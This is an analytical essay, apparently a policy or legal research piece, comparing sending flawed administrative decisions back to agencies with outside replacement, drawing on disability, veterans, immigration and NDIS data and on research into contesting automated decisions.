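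| Australia (Creyke and McMillan) | Decisions set aside by the Federal Court | About 60% | None |
| US disability (GAO) | About 57,000 | 66% | 70% of all decisions by the agency's judges |
| US immigration (Walker and Saywell) | 213 | 51% | 21% of immigrants with lawyers |
| US veterans (Ridgway and Ames) | 225 issues | 15% at once, 41% eventually | 12–15% of issues before the Board |

On this comparison, disability claimants whose cases came back from court did about as well as the average person at a disability hearing. It isn't clear whether this is encouraging. Their claims might be weaker than average, because a judge had already refused them all, or stronger, because a court had found something wrong with each refusal or the agency had admitted it. These two effects may roughly cancel out.

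Those odds have probably changed. NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), an update from an association of claimants' representatives, reports that disability judges allowed 51% of claims in 2024, up from 45% in 2023. If returned cases still follow the general rate, claimants now win a smaller share of them than they did in GAO's period.

The immigration comparison is looser. The 21% comes from a 2015 study that Walker and Saywell cite, which covers people in removal proceedings generally, including many who had no good ground for staying. People who have already persuaded an appeal court that the Board made a mistake are a very different group.

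### Why the results differ

The kind of mistake the court finds probably explains part of the difference. In 2016, nearly half of the veterans' court's recorded reasons for sending issues back concerned a point that the Board had discussed, but not fully enough. The Board can correct that by explaining its decision better and still refuse again. In the English cases, the court had held the decision itself unlawful, which often means that the public body had applied the wrong test or ignored something it had to consider. Correcting such a mistake is more likely to change the outcome.

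The disability cases seem to include both kinds. Some federal judges told GAO that they did not always think a refusal was wrong, only that the written explanation failed to support it. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) quotes a 2007 letter in which the agency's chief judge admitted that most returned decisions had failed to follow the agency's own policy. GAO couldn't find out whether claimants in the second group won more often, because two offices in the agency recorded the reasons for returns under different headings and neither set of records was reliable. The other studies don't sort their outcomes by type of mistake either, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

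If it is right, an order requiring only better reasons would help the care-hours claimant much less than a ruling that the agency must by law count night-time seizures.

The strength of the cases also matters. About 3% of the disability judges' decisions reach a federal court, and claimants choose which ones. In about 15% of those cases, the agency asks the court to send the claim back because its own lawyer and its internal appeal body have concluded that they can't defend the refusal. Such cases should be strong, at least on the law. Courts reviewing immigration decisions have rejected a smaller share than courts reviewing disability decisions. Gelbach and Marcus report that in the mid-2010s the courts upheld almost 89% of the immigration decisions they reviewed, and infer that the remaining 11% involved fairly serious errors.

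However, in the disability system, courts that send back more cases do not seem to send back weaker ones. A report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (2016) found that federal judges in Brooklyn had recently sent back about 70% of disability cases, compared with 20% in Little Rock. If Brooklyn's judges were just readier to send cases back, their returned cases should be weaker and fail more often. GAO's older and broader figures show little sign of this. In 2005 the courts in one region returned 35% of cases and those in another returned 74%, but over the preceding decade claimants' success rate after a return varied only from 62% to 72% between regions. The 2016 report suggests that the agency may decide claims less well in some places than in others. Courts in the places where it does worse would then receive more bad refusals, and could send back many more cases without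 sending back weaker ones.

The effect of having a lawyer is hard to separate from the effect of new evidence, because lawyers find much of the evidence. Many veterans first get a lawyer when they reach the court, so the lawyer's first chance to add evidence comes after the court has sent the case back. This fits the 2011 figures, in which 53 of the 57 issues that the agency granted only after the Board had sent them down again succeeded on new evidence.

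In the immigration study, 197 of the 213 people had lawyers, compared with fewer than two in five people in removal proceedings generally. Winners and losers in the study had lawyers at about the same rate (99 of 108 winners and 40 of 44 losers), but the high overall rate may help explain why the whole group did well. Cutting legal aid could therefore lower the success rate of returned cases even if courts and agencies behaved as before.

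Some wins come from settlements, where nobody decides the case again on its merits. In several of the immigration cases that ended early, the government had agreed to drop the proceedings. Bondy and colleagues think some English public bodies gave way to avoid the cost of more litigation. An agency that can simply rerun a formula has less reason to settle.

### Would they have won anyway?

Suppose the care-hours agency reconsiders the case a year after a court sends it back and awards 32 hours. The court's order may be the reason, but the seizures may also have become more frequent during the year, or the neurologist may have written a clearer letter that would have persuaded the agency without the order.

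Officials gave GAO two explanations for the 66% success rate. They said that the court's written judgment helped the agency's judges decide more accurately, which would be a real effect of sending the case back. They also said that people's disabilities changed during the long appeals. GAO could not tell how many awards each explanation accounted for. Ridgway and Ames likewise write that veterans' conditions often get worse while they wait.

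Some awards may have little to do with the evidence or the judgment. To estimate the costs and benefits of court review, Gelbach and Marcus assume that in a quarter of the awards after a return, judges grant benefits to people who aren't disabled in order to get rid of a troublesome case. This figure is a guess. If it is right, about 50% of returned claimants win and deserve to, rather than 66%.

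Under the old system, a veteran with new evidence could also reopen a refused claim instead of going to court. Many of the 60 veterans' issues that succeeded on new evidence might have succeeded that way too. Having the case sent back would still have helped these veterans, because benefits on a reopened claim were usually paid only from a later date.

The English study comes closest to having a comparison group, because Bondy and colleagues also asked about claimants who lost in court. Of the 95 claimants who had won at least in part, 75 (79%) got some tangible benefit, such as a service, a decision or compensation, compared with 41 of the 103 who had lost (40%). In one case a court upheld a council's plan to cut respite care for disabled people, but the council then left the care as it was. Bringing a case can evidently lead an agency to change its decision even when the court finds nothing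 wrong.

The gap between 79% and 40% is perhaps the best available indication of how much winning in court helps. It probably overstates the effect, because the winners likely had better cases to begin with. It also includes all kinds of benefit, not only a better decision after a case is sent back.

The veterans' court may offer a better test. In 2016 one judge there sent back 60% of issues and another only 26%. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two judges' veterans should be similar, and any difference in how many eventually received benefits would be due mainly to the judges. If the first judge's veterans received benefits no more often than the second's, it would be hard to argue that the extra returns had helped them. None of these studies makes that comparison, but the judges differ enough to make it worth trying.

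A second refusal is just as easy to misread, because the claimant may have received a proper explanation or a hearing for the first time. Those are real benefits, although few people would think them worth a two-year wait.

Some of these doubts disappear when the decision is automated. The care-hours formula would give the same result after a return even if the seizures had become more frequent, and a judge's generosity or wish to clear a difficult file could not affect it. If the award goes up after a return, somebody has probably assessed the claimant by hand, entered different answers or changed the tool. For the same reason, the success rates in the table probably overstate a claimant's chances when an agency responds to a court by running the form again.

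### What the wait costs

Sending a case back delays the outcome even for claimants who win. In Walker and Saywell's immigration cases, the wait averaged 2.2 years and ranged from 99 days to more than nine years. About 30% of cases finished within a year, and 14% took more than four. These figures slightly understate the waits, because for the 20 unfinished cases the researchers could count only up to the last decision in the records.

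The median wait was 578.5 days for people who obtained relief, not much less than the 602.5 days for those who did not. It was 965.5 days where the proceedings were closed or ended, which may partly reflect deliberate delay. An immigrant who expects to qualify for another kind of permission has a reason to prolong the case, and the government sometimes agrees to wait. Others may have been glad of the extra time with their families. Unlike these immigrants, the care-hours claimant would gain nothing by waiting.

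Delay may also cause some of the losses. Nobody knows whether the nine people who missed their hearings had moved, lost touch with their lawyers or given up. Valdiviezo-Galdamez's case shows how a claim can go unresolved for years. An appeal court sent it back in 2007, and the Board dismissed his appeal in 2008, when he had no lawyer. The court sent the case back again in 2011, by which time he had found a lawyer. In 2014 the Board passed it to an immigration judge, who had not finished it when the government released its records.

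Giving returned cases priority only partly reduces the delay. The Social Security Administration puts them at the front of the queue, but in the 2006 fiscal year it still took nearly a year on average to deal with one. Disability claimants may already have spent more than 1,000 days on their claims before they can file in federal court. Gelbach and Marcus put a typical award at about $1,500 a month, so another year's wait delays about $18,000. The agency may eventually pay the arrears, but the claimant has to live on something else until then.

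Agencies that give returned matters no priority could take much longer. Unless a court keeps control of the case or orders the agency to act, a returned matter competes with the agency's other work, and a change of government or a budget cut can lower its priority further. Glicksman and Hammond (2017) make this point about regulations in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*, but it seems to apply to individual claims too.

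Sending cases back also takes hearing time from other claimants. Gelbach and Marcus assume that each returned disability case takes as much of a judge's time as two new ones. On that assumption, the 8,646 cases that courts sent back in the 2015 fiscal year displaced more than 17,000 first hearings, or roughly a year's work for 52 judges. Gelbach and Marcus weigh this and the courts' own costs against the value of the benefits that returned claimants rightly receive. They estimate that the net effect is close to zero, with a likely gain or loss of no more than $10–15 million. The result depends heavily on how much one thinks a dollar is worth to a disabled person compared with a taxpayer.

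Judging by the veterans' figures, this effect can become large. In the 1980s an appeal to the Board took between 398 and 499 days on average. The veterans' court issued its first opinions in 1990, and by 2016 the average had reached 2,120 days, including time spent on returns to local offices. Ridgway and Ames regard the increase as a direct result of the court's work.

The long trend alone doesn't prove that, because appeals also became more complicated for other reasons and the Board changed how it counted time spent on returns in 2009. The timing of the first jump is more persuasive. In the decade before the court existed, the Board sent between 13% and 21% of its cases back to local offices each year. In 1992, with the court's early rulings in force, it sent back just over 50%. In its annual reports from those years, the Board attributed the increase to the need to write decisions that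 would survive review. Most of the veterans who waited longer as a result had never gone to court.

A later ruling had a similar but smaller effect. In 2016 the veterans' court held, in *Correia v. McDonald*, that examiners must test injured joints in particular ways whenever possible. The share of such issues that the Board sent back for more evidence rose from 54% to 62% in one month and then kept climbing. Refusals fell, but grants fell slightly too, which suggests that some veterans who would otherwise have won at once had to wait for another examination.

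## Whether an outside reviewer decides better than a second run

When an agency decides a returned case again, it may correct a mistake or replace a correct decision with a wrong one. Some decisions stay the same because they were right the first time. Success rates alone therefore can't show whether the agency's second attempt or an outside reviewer is more likely to produce the right decision.

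### A simple model

Suppose that a challenged decision is wrong with probability *w*. A remedy corrects a wrong decision with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *b*. Some people then end up with a wrong decision because the remedy failed to correct it, and others because the remedy spoiled a right one. Together they make up this share of everyone who challenged a decision:

*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*b*

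The figures that follow are illustrative, because none of the studies described so far measured these quantities. Imagine an agency that rarely changes its mind when a case comes back. It corrects 30% of its wrong decisions and spoils 5% of its right ones. An outside reviewer who replaces decisions is bolder, correcting 80% and spoiling 15%. The shares of wrong decisions left over are then:

- after sending back, 0.7*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), which is 0.05 + 0.65*w*;
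- after replacing, 0.2*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*), which is 0.15 + 0.05*w*.

Replacing leaves fewer errors when 0.15 + 0.05*w* is smaller than 0.05 + 0.65*w*, which is when *w* is more than 1/6, or about 17%. The table shows how many of 1,000 challenged decisions would be wrong.

| Wrong at the start | After leaving them alone | After sending back | After replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 115 | 155 |
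| 160 | 160 | 154 | 158 |
| 200 | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| 500 | 500 | 375 | 175 |

In the top row both remedies do more harm than good, because there are 900 right decisions to spoil and only 100 wrong ones to correct. On these figures, sending back is the best of the three options only when between about 14% and 17% of the challenged decisions are wrong. Different figures would widen or narrow that band, but a cautious second look is best only when errors are common enough to be worth looking for and rare enough that a bolder reviewer would spoil too many right decisions.

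The threshold depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. A reviewer who corrected only 40% of wrong decisions and still spoiled 15% of right ones would beat the agency only if more than half of the challenged decisions were wrong. A reviewer who corrected more wrong decisions than the agency and spoiled no more right ones would be better at any error rate.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Leaving a disabled person 12 hours short of care each week is arguably worse than paying for hours somebody doesn't need. If an uncorrected mistake does three times as much harm as a spoiled decision, the threshold for replacing falls from 1/6 to 1/16. The formula also counts an award of 26 hours as wrong for somebody who needs 32, although 26 is much better than 20.

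Suppose that half of the challenged decisions are wrong, and that each time a court sends them back, the agency may correct a wrong decision or spoil a right one. The court would have to send the cases back six times to leave fewer errors than if it had replaced the decisions once. Even six is optimistic, because an official who has missed something once will probably miss it again.

### Running the tool again

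Rerunning a fixed formula on the same form changes no decisions, so *c* and *b* are both zero and the share of wrong decisions stays at *w*. The care-hours claimant still gets 20 hours. With the illustrative figures, an outside reviewer would do better than a rerun if more than about 16% of the challenged awards were wrong.

A rerun can work if somebody first corrects the inputs. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts look too high for her income. If the bank's records are wrong or out of date, it can check them with her, correct them and run the application again. For a mistake like this, sending the case back may be as accurate as replacing the decision, and no outsider has to assess her finances. A rerun with corrected inputs wouldn't help the care-hours claimant, whose answers were all correct.

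Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a machine learning model, such as the random numbers it starts from. With the same data and methods, they could have produced many other models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, suggest using that disagreement as evidence.

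Suppose 100 equally good models assess one loan application, and 70 refuse it while 30 approve it. Either 30 or 70 of them are wrong about this applicant, depending on which decision the data support, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. A bank that happened to use one of the 70 would need a reason to prefer that model's answer to the other models' answers.

This could give an outside reviewer a rough minimum for the chance of error in a single case, which is more useful than an average over all appeals. But it covers only errors in how a model uses its data. If developers trained 100 models on the care-hours form, all 100 might give 20 hours, because none would have data on seizures. If an agency reran the loan application through another of the 100 models, any improvement would be luck, since the new model would have no more information about the applicant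 than the old one.

### When Britain swapped appeals for internal reviews

British immigration law provides the closest thing to a real test of internal against outside review. The Immigration Act 2014 cut the types of decision that people could appeal to an independent tribunal from 17 to four, mainly asylum and human rights cases. Many other refused applicants could instead pay £80 for an "administrative review" within the Home Office, the government department responsible for immigration.

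About 49% of appeals succeeded under the old system, according to Tomlinson and Thomas. Internal reviews of decisions made inside the country succeeded 8% of the time in 2015–16 and 3.4% of the time in 2016–17. For decisions made at the border, the rates were 22% and 6.8%. (A table in the same article gives 18% for immigration reviews in 2015–16, which doesn't match the in-country figure.)

In the model, a remedy changes a decision either by correcting a wrong one or by spoiling a right one, so the success rate is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*b*. We know only the success rate, so we can't work out *w*, *c* or *b* without making assumptions. If tribunals correct 80% of wrong decisions and spoil 15% of right ones, a success rate of 49% means that about 52% of the appealed decisions were wrong. Suppose that the same share of decisions was wrong when people asked for internal reviews. The reviewers then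 corrected at most about 15% of the wrong decisions in the first year and about 7% in the second, and fewer if they also spoiled some right ones.

But the reviewers could have been as good at catching errors as the tribunal. If they caught 80% of the errors and only 10% of the decisions they saw were wrong, the result would be the same 8%. Deciding between these readings requires looking at how the two systems worked.

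As with social security, different kinds of people may have used the two systems. The rules also differed. A tribunal heard the whole case again, while an internal reviewer looked for "case-working errors", such as a misapplied rule, and normally had to disregard new evidence. An applicant who could have won an appeal by producing one more bank statement would lose the review even if the reviewer did everything properly.

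These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The Home Office had concluded that about 60% of successful appeals, or about 29% of all appeals, succeeded because of its own caseworking errors, which internal review was supposed to catch. Inspectors also found that junior, temporary staff with little or no experience of immigration law were doing many of the early reviews, and that their letters relied heavily on the original refusal. Ministers had promised to investigate any gap between the success rates of reviews and appeals, but this didn't happen. The reviewers probably missed a lot of errors, though nobody can say how many.

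Internal review sometimes has a high success rate. When a private company, Concentrix, checked tax credit claims for the British government, about 90% of the people who asked for a reconsideration won. The rate was probably high more because the company's first decisions were poor than because the reviewers were good.

Asylum applicants kept their right to appeal to an independent tribunal. *Overview of statistical practice*, a page of British asylum figures, reports that 39.5% of asylum appeals succeeded in 2025. So the tribunal still often disagrees with the Home Office, but the same refusals were not reviewed internally, so we can't compare the two.

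### Better reviews, but slower ones

The internal reviews seem to have improved. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that inspectors read 121 reviews decided by the Home Office's main review unit between March 2024 and March 2025. In most, the reviewers were good at finding and correcting caseworking errors, although almost a quarter of the letters contained spelling or grammar mistakes. But the inspectors thought the much smaller team that reviews decisions made at the border had paid too little attention to the reasoning in seven of the 11 cases they sampled.

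A 2019 inspection found that reviewers were generally effective when the error was objective, such as an overlooked document. But it called the process "of little or no value" when an official had refused an application because they didn't believe the applicant. The reviewer saw the same papers as the original official and had no way of forming a fresh opinion. An average success rate can therefore be misleading, because the same reviewers can have a high *c* for one kind of error and a *c* close to zero for another.

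Some internal reviews also send the case back. If a reviewer decides that the Home Office should reconsider a visa refusal made overseas, the case returns to the original unit, and sometimes to the person who refused it. Tuckett points out that this raises questions about independence and adds another stage.

The government's main argument for internal review was that it would be quick and cheap. The original target was 28 days, when comparable appeals took between 12 and 16 weeks. But the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026) gives an average of 362 days for 2024. Applicants have between seven and 28 days to ask for a review.

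A review still costs much less than an appeal. The Home Office puts the cost at £246 for a review and about £1,476 for an appeal, and estimates that the change saved taxpayers £182 million over ten years, assuming that everybody who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed. It also acknowledges that its data made it hard to assess the quality of decisions directly, so the £182 million reflects only the lower cost of reviews, which may have been less accurate than appeals.

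A review costs about a sixth as much as an appeal, but it may not save the government money per success, because it also succeeds about a sixth as often. If 8% of reviews succeed at £246 each, the government spends about £3,100 for every successful review. If 49% of appeals succeed at £1,476 each, it spends about £3,000 for every successful appeal. This comparison is too rough to rely on, because the costs and success rates come from different years and not every success corrects an error.

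More recent success rates exist only for the border team, which overturned 141 of the 1,010 cases it had received since 2021, or 14%. Tuckett points out that overturn rates indicate the quality of the original decisions only if the reviews are reliable. Given what the inspectors thought of their sample, the 14% rate might mean that border officers are usually right, or that the reviewers are missing errors.

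### People who check a computer's answer

When a court sends back an automated decision, the official who takes it over will usually be looking at a figure on a screen and may be inclined to trust it, whereas an internal reviewer checking a colleague's work can at least disagree with a person.

The older research is somewhat encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They had other information about the families, which may have helped them notice the errors.

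*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better at the task than the system, and to hurt when the system was better. So a human check is most valuable on questions the human can answer better than the system.

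Training people to use AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, but those who received some advice with deliberately planted errors scored more than ten percentage points lower than the others. The trial was small, and a doctor under time pressure may be more trusting than a tribunal that has set aside a morning for one case.

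AI systems have become much more capable since these experiments. A reviewer who defers to one will now be right more often, but that also makes it harder to stay alert for the cases where the system is wrong. An official's signature may add little protection in those cases.

The hotline study suggests that giving the official the neurologist's letter might help the care-hours claimant, because the letter contains information the tool lacks. With only the form and the figure of 20, the official would have no basis for disagreeing with the figure. It might also help if the official worked out the hours from the letter before seeing the tool's answer. A court could require this when it sends the case back.

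### What the claimant has to show

Whether a second look will work therefore depends a lot on the claimant's evidence. Organisations that use machine learning often explain the decision, but an explanation can serve quite different purposes.

Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from what researchers call recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have earned an interview can go and do one. This advice assumes that the rejection was sound. Somebody who contests a decision thinks it was wrong when it was made, and may be dealing with an organisation that doesn't want to find out whether it made a mistake.

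Recourse makes almost no sense in the care-hours case. A claimant who learns that one more daily task would have meant 23 hours can act on that only by getting worse or lying on the form.

Huang and Grote describe two standards of evidence for contesting a decision. Evidence meets the "triggering" standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that somebody should look again. It meets the "overturn" standard if it is enough to change the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability by the triggering standard, which is easier to meet. The distinction also fits the choice of remedy rather well, since a reviewer with evidence of a possible error could reasonably send a case back but would need stronger evidence to replace the decision.

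Freiesleben and colleagues show why common kinds of explanation tend not to meet the overturn standard. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved an almost identical applicant. If both applicants deserve the same answer, the bank's model must be wrong about one of them, but the right answer might be to refuse both. Similar applicants also sometimes deserve different answers. A bank can properly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

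Another popular method, called LIME, changes the inputs slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. It might show that asking for a bigger loan makes approval more likely, which seems backwards. Under certain conditions, this proves that the model's estimate of the chance of repayment is wrong for some similar applicants. The estimate for this applicant could still be accurate, or slightly off but on the correct side of the bank's cut-off.

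Freiesleben and colleagues say that explanations like these establish an error "somewhere" in the neighbourhood. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so this is a weak reason to overturn one decision. It may still be a good reason to have a person look at the file, which is all the triggering standard requires.

Discrimination is a partial exception. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired if he had been white and everything else had stayed the same. They think this entitles him to demand that the employer revoke the decision, because race shouldn't have counted no matter who the best candidate was. But this doesn't prove that Kenji was the best candidate, so the natural remedy may be a new decision that ignores race.

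Finding the right counterfactual can take many tests. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Ten such characteristics would give 1,023 combinations to test. An employer that chooses which explanations to provide can also leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker who knows what to ask. The limit is necessary because enough questions may let someone reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people.

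### Evidence that can change the answer

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision by the organisation's own standards. The first is a mistake in the person's record, as with Aisha's debts, if correcting it would change the result. The second is disagreement among equally good models, as with the 100 that assessed one loan. The third is "overruling evidence", or relevant facts the tool never took into account. For example, a student whose work a detection tool flags as cheating might produce old drafts and the document's version history.

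The neurologist's letter is overruling evidence. The award of 20 hours may be the best possible answer when the agency knows only what is on the form, but not once it also knows about the seizures.

Freiesleben and colleagues give a mathematical argument for considering such evidence. They prove that if a decision-maker predicts as well as the available information allows, extra information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, because the decision-maker can ignore any fact that turns out to be useless. Real reviewers don't predict that well. They could spoil a right decision by, for example, giving too much weight to a moving letter or a confident expert. So the proof supports letting the evidence in, but it doesn't guarantee that a tribunal will use it well.

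It can also be hard to judge how much weight the evidence deserves. No formula turns an unexpected fact into a new score, so the person affected has to explain why the fact matters. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply to him. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he may well be in the other 5%. To argue this, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, which many patients wouldn't know.

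Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate over evidence like this. They leave open who should mediate when the two sides have conflicting interests, as the care-hours agency and its claimants do. A merits tribunal is an obvious candidate, because it can ask the neurologist how many hours "substantial help at night" means and doesn't have to pay for those hours.

British immigration reviewers mostly cannot consider this kind of evidence, so *c* is zero for any mistake that only a new document would reveal, however careful the reviewer is. The Home Office made an exception for the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens stay after Britain left the EU. Reviewers in those cases could consider new proof of residence. These cases took an average of 523 days in 2024, and the Home Office blames the new evidence for much of the delay, including delays to other people's reviews.

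It has therefore decided to keep the restriction. It also intends to keep the original policy on applicants whom an official didn't believe, under which a reviewer considers only whether that judgment was unreasonable or perverse. This approach is defensible for a quick check for clerical errors, but it is a poor substitute for an appeal when the dispute is about something the first official never saw.

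### Feeling fairly treated

People also care about how a review treats them, and researchers have mostly studied this by asking participants about hypothetical cases. The main experiments predate 2025, so participants had in mind simpler systems than today's.

Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, used an online experiment to test several ways of appealing against automated social media moderation decisions. None of the methods made people feel more in control, or rate the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, than people who had no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself, which a ruling on a single post could not have settled.

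Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also thought a human review in which they could take part was the fairest. One of their reasons was that it seemed most likely to go their way, so people may favour human review partly because they hope to win.

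Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about a loan application. People thought the process was fairer when they could contest the decision, and felt better informed when they got an explanation. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight of the decision made a difference. This is slightly at odds with the preference for human reviewers in the earlier study, but supervising a system in the background is different from listening to an appeal.

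According to Tomlinson and Thomas, a 2014–15 survey found that British benefit claimants were less satisfied with compulsory internal review than with any other dealing they had with the department. Some felt it was a rubber stamp. They had some grounds for this, since claimants commonly scored no points at first, scored none again at review after sending in more information, and then got the maximum from a tribunal.

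None of these findings measures whether a review reaches the right answer. A claimant could have a patient, courteous hearing and still leave with 20 hours. Aisha could get her mortgage because a clerk corrected a number, without anyone listening to her. An agency that judged its reviews by satisfaction surveys might spend money on friendlier letters when it needed better evidence.

Still, letting claimants take part in a review can make it more accurate as well as more pleasant. Tomlinson and Thomas describe how British tribunals meet claimants in person and help them feel confident enough to talk about private matters. The form in the care-hours case had no question about what happens at night. A judge who asks the claimant about it gives them a chance to be heard and can learn what the form missed.

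## Reviewers who must use the same assessment tool

A judge who asks what happens at night will learn about the seizures, but that helps the claimant only if the law lets the judge depart from the tool's result. A tribunal with the formal power to replace the award may still be unable to grant 32 hours if it must apply the same formula as the agency and the evidence it accepts cannot change the result.

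Australia will soon test this difference on a large scale in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which supports about 750,000 people. From April 2027, the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, will start setting their budgets with a standard assessment and a calculation fixed in legal rules. Participants will still be able to appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, but the rules will also bind the tribunal.

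### From separate supports to a calculated total

Under the old method, which still applies to current plans, officials decide which individual supports a person reasonably needs. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, participants have largely relied on reports from health professionals to ask for a particular level of funding. Computer tools already help draft and cost the plans, but staff can change a draft before they approve it. If staff leave out night-time care, the participant can show the tribunal a neurologist's letter, and the tribunal can add the care to the plan.

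The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper published in August, describes the new method. It works roughly like this:

1. An NDIA assessor interviews the participant about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and self-care, and records how often they need support and how much. The interview follows a modified version of I-CAN, a questionnaire that disability services have used for about 20 years.
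2. A second questionnaire covers the participant's circumstances, including housing and help from family. If a need requires more detail, the assessor also completes one or more of 23 targeted assessments.
3. Rules convert the answers into types of support, and the assessor writes a report. Another NDIA official, the delegate, checks that the report is complete.
4. The budget method calculates an amount for each type of support. For help at home, it estimates the hours needed and multiplies them by a price, with a reduction for help from family and an adjustment for remote areas. Other supports have set amounts or depend on quotes.
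5. The delegate approves a plan containing the total budget. The participant can spend part of the money fairly freely and must spend the rest on stated items, such as changes to a bathroom.

One of the 23 targeted assessments covers epilepsy and seizures, so the NDIS will have a place for the information that the invented care-hours form leaves out. But a seizure assessment might record how often seizures happen without recording whether somebody has to be in the house, or the budget rules might allow two hours a night for a need that takes more.

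A gap like that would matter more than it does now because new plans can last up to five years. A person who is short 12 hours a week for five years misses 3,120 hours of care.

### Two accounts of the tribunal's role

In November 2025, NDIA managers explained the new method to several hundred staff in Queensland. *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025), a Guardian Australia report, described a recording of the session. A director told staff that the tool's budget was "not a recommendation". The delegate could accept the assessment behind it or ask for a replacement assessment, but could not change the budget.

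A senior manager then passed on legal advice about appeals. If a participant convinced the tribunal that the assessment didn't reflect their needs, the tribunal could order the agency to do another one. It could not have an outsider do the assessment, and, according to the briefing, it could no longer alter the plan or restore funding. In December, NDIA executives confirmed to a Senate hearing that participants would in most cases be unable to appeal to any outside body about their total funding (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*).

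A month later, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing published a calmer account in its fact sheet *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026). It says that the tribunal's role "does not change" and that the tribunal will still take the delegate's place and use the delegate's powers. The tribunal can consider whether the assessment captured the participant's needs and whether the delegate applied the budget rules correctly, and it can arrange a replacement for all or part of the assessment.

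These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A tribunal that takes the delegate's place is bound by the same limits, as the High Court held in 2019. If the delegate can't choose a budget, neither can the tribunal. The tribunal's legal role can therefore stay the same while it loses most of its practical control over funding. The fact sheet explains the legal position fairly, but a participant who read only that the role "does not change" could easily expect the tribunal to add night-time care as it does today.

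### What the tribunal could change

The officials were right that an agency employee must carry out any new assessment. The August consultation paper defines an assessor as a trained and accredited NDIA employee who does original or replacement assessments under section 32L of the scheme's Act. So when the fact sheet says that the tribunal can "arrange" a replacement, it must mean that the tribunal can have the agency do one, which in effect sends the most important part of the case back to the agency.

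But the officials went too far if they meant that the tribunal could never alter a plan. Suppose the assessment is sound and its report records that the participant's sister had already moved overseas, but the delegate still deducts hours for her help. The tribunal can apply the rules correctly and, under its general power to substitute decisions, should be able to put the right budget in the plan without another assessment. It can also reconsider how the participant may manage and spend the money.

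Section 47A of the Act, in the October 2024 text on the Federal Register of Legislation, also lets the agency vary a new-style budget if the participant's life, health or safety would otherwise be at risk, now or later, or if a significant change in needs calls for crisis or emergency funding. A separate section lets the agency pay a claim that exceeds the budget if somebody faces an imminent threat. A participant can appeal if the agency refuses to vary a plan, so the tribunal could presumably use the section 47A power itself.

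The table applies all this to the care-hours claimant, as if they were an NDIS participant whose new budget covered only 20 hours.

| What went wrong | What the tribunal could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor skipped the seizure assessment | Get the agency to do the missing part | A new budget, possibly for 32 hours |
| The delegate misapplied the budget rules | Apply them correctly and replace the budget | The right figure, without another assessment |
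| The seizure assessment has no question about needing someone there at night | Get the agency to repeat an assessment with the same gap | 20 hours again |
| The budget rules allow too few hours for this kind of seizure | Apply the rules | 20 hours |
| The claimant is in danger without more care, and the agency refuses to vary the plan | Use the safety power | Some extra funding |

The final rules could change some of these results. The safety power looks especially useful for somebody who has seizures alone at night, but it may not produce 32 hours. The consultation paper says the agency will also use the budget method to calculate variations, with different steps for different reasons. It also describes variations as mainly for short-term changes. If the rules for safety cases produce the standard hours again, the tribunal will be able to increase the budget but have no usable way to set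 the right amount.

A repeat assessment is also risky because it can reduce the assessed needs as well as increase them. A claimant who is sure only that 20 hours is too low might reasonably worry about getting 18. The replacement is most likely to help when the first assessor missed something specific, such as a hospital report. It seems less likely to help when the dispute is about judgment, since the second assessor works for the same employer and asks the same questions. Similarly, British immigration reviewers caught overlooked documents but added little when an official had disbelieved the applicant.

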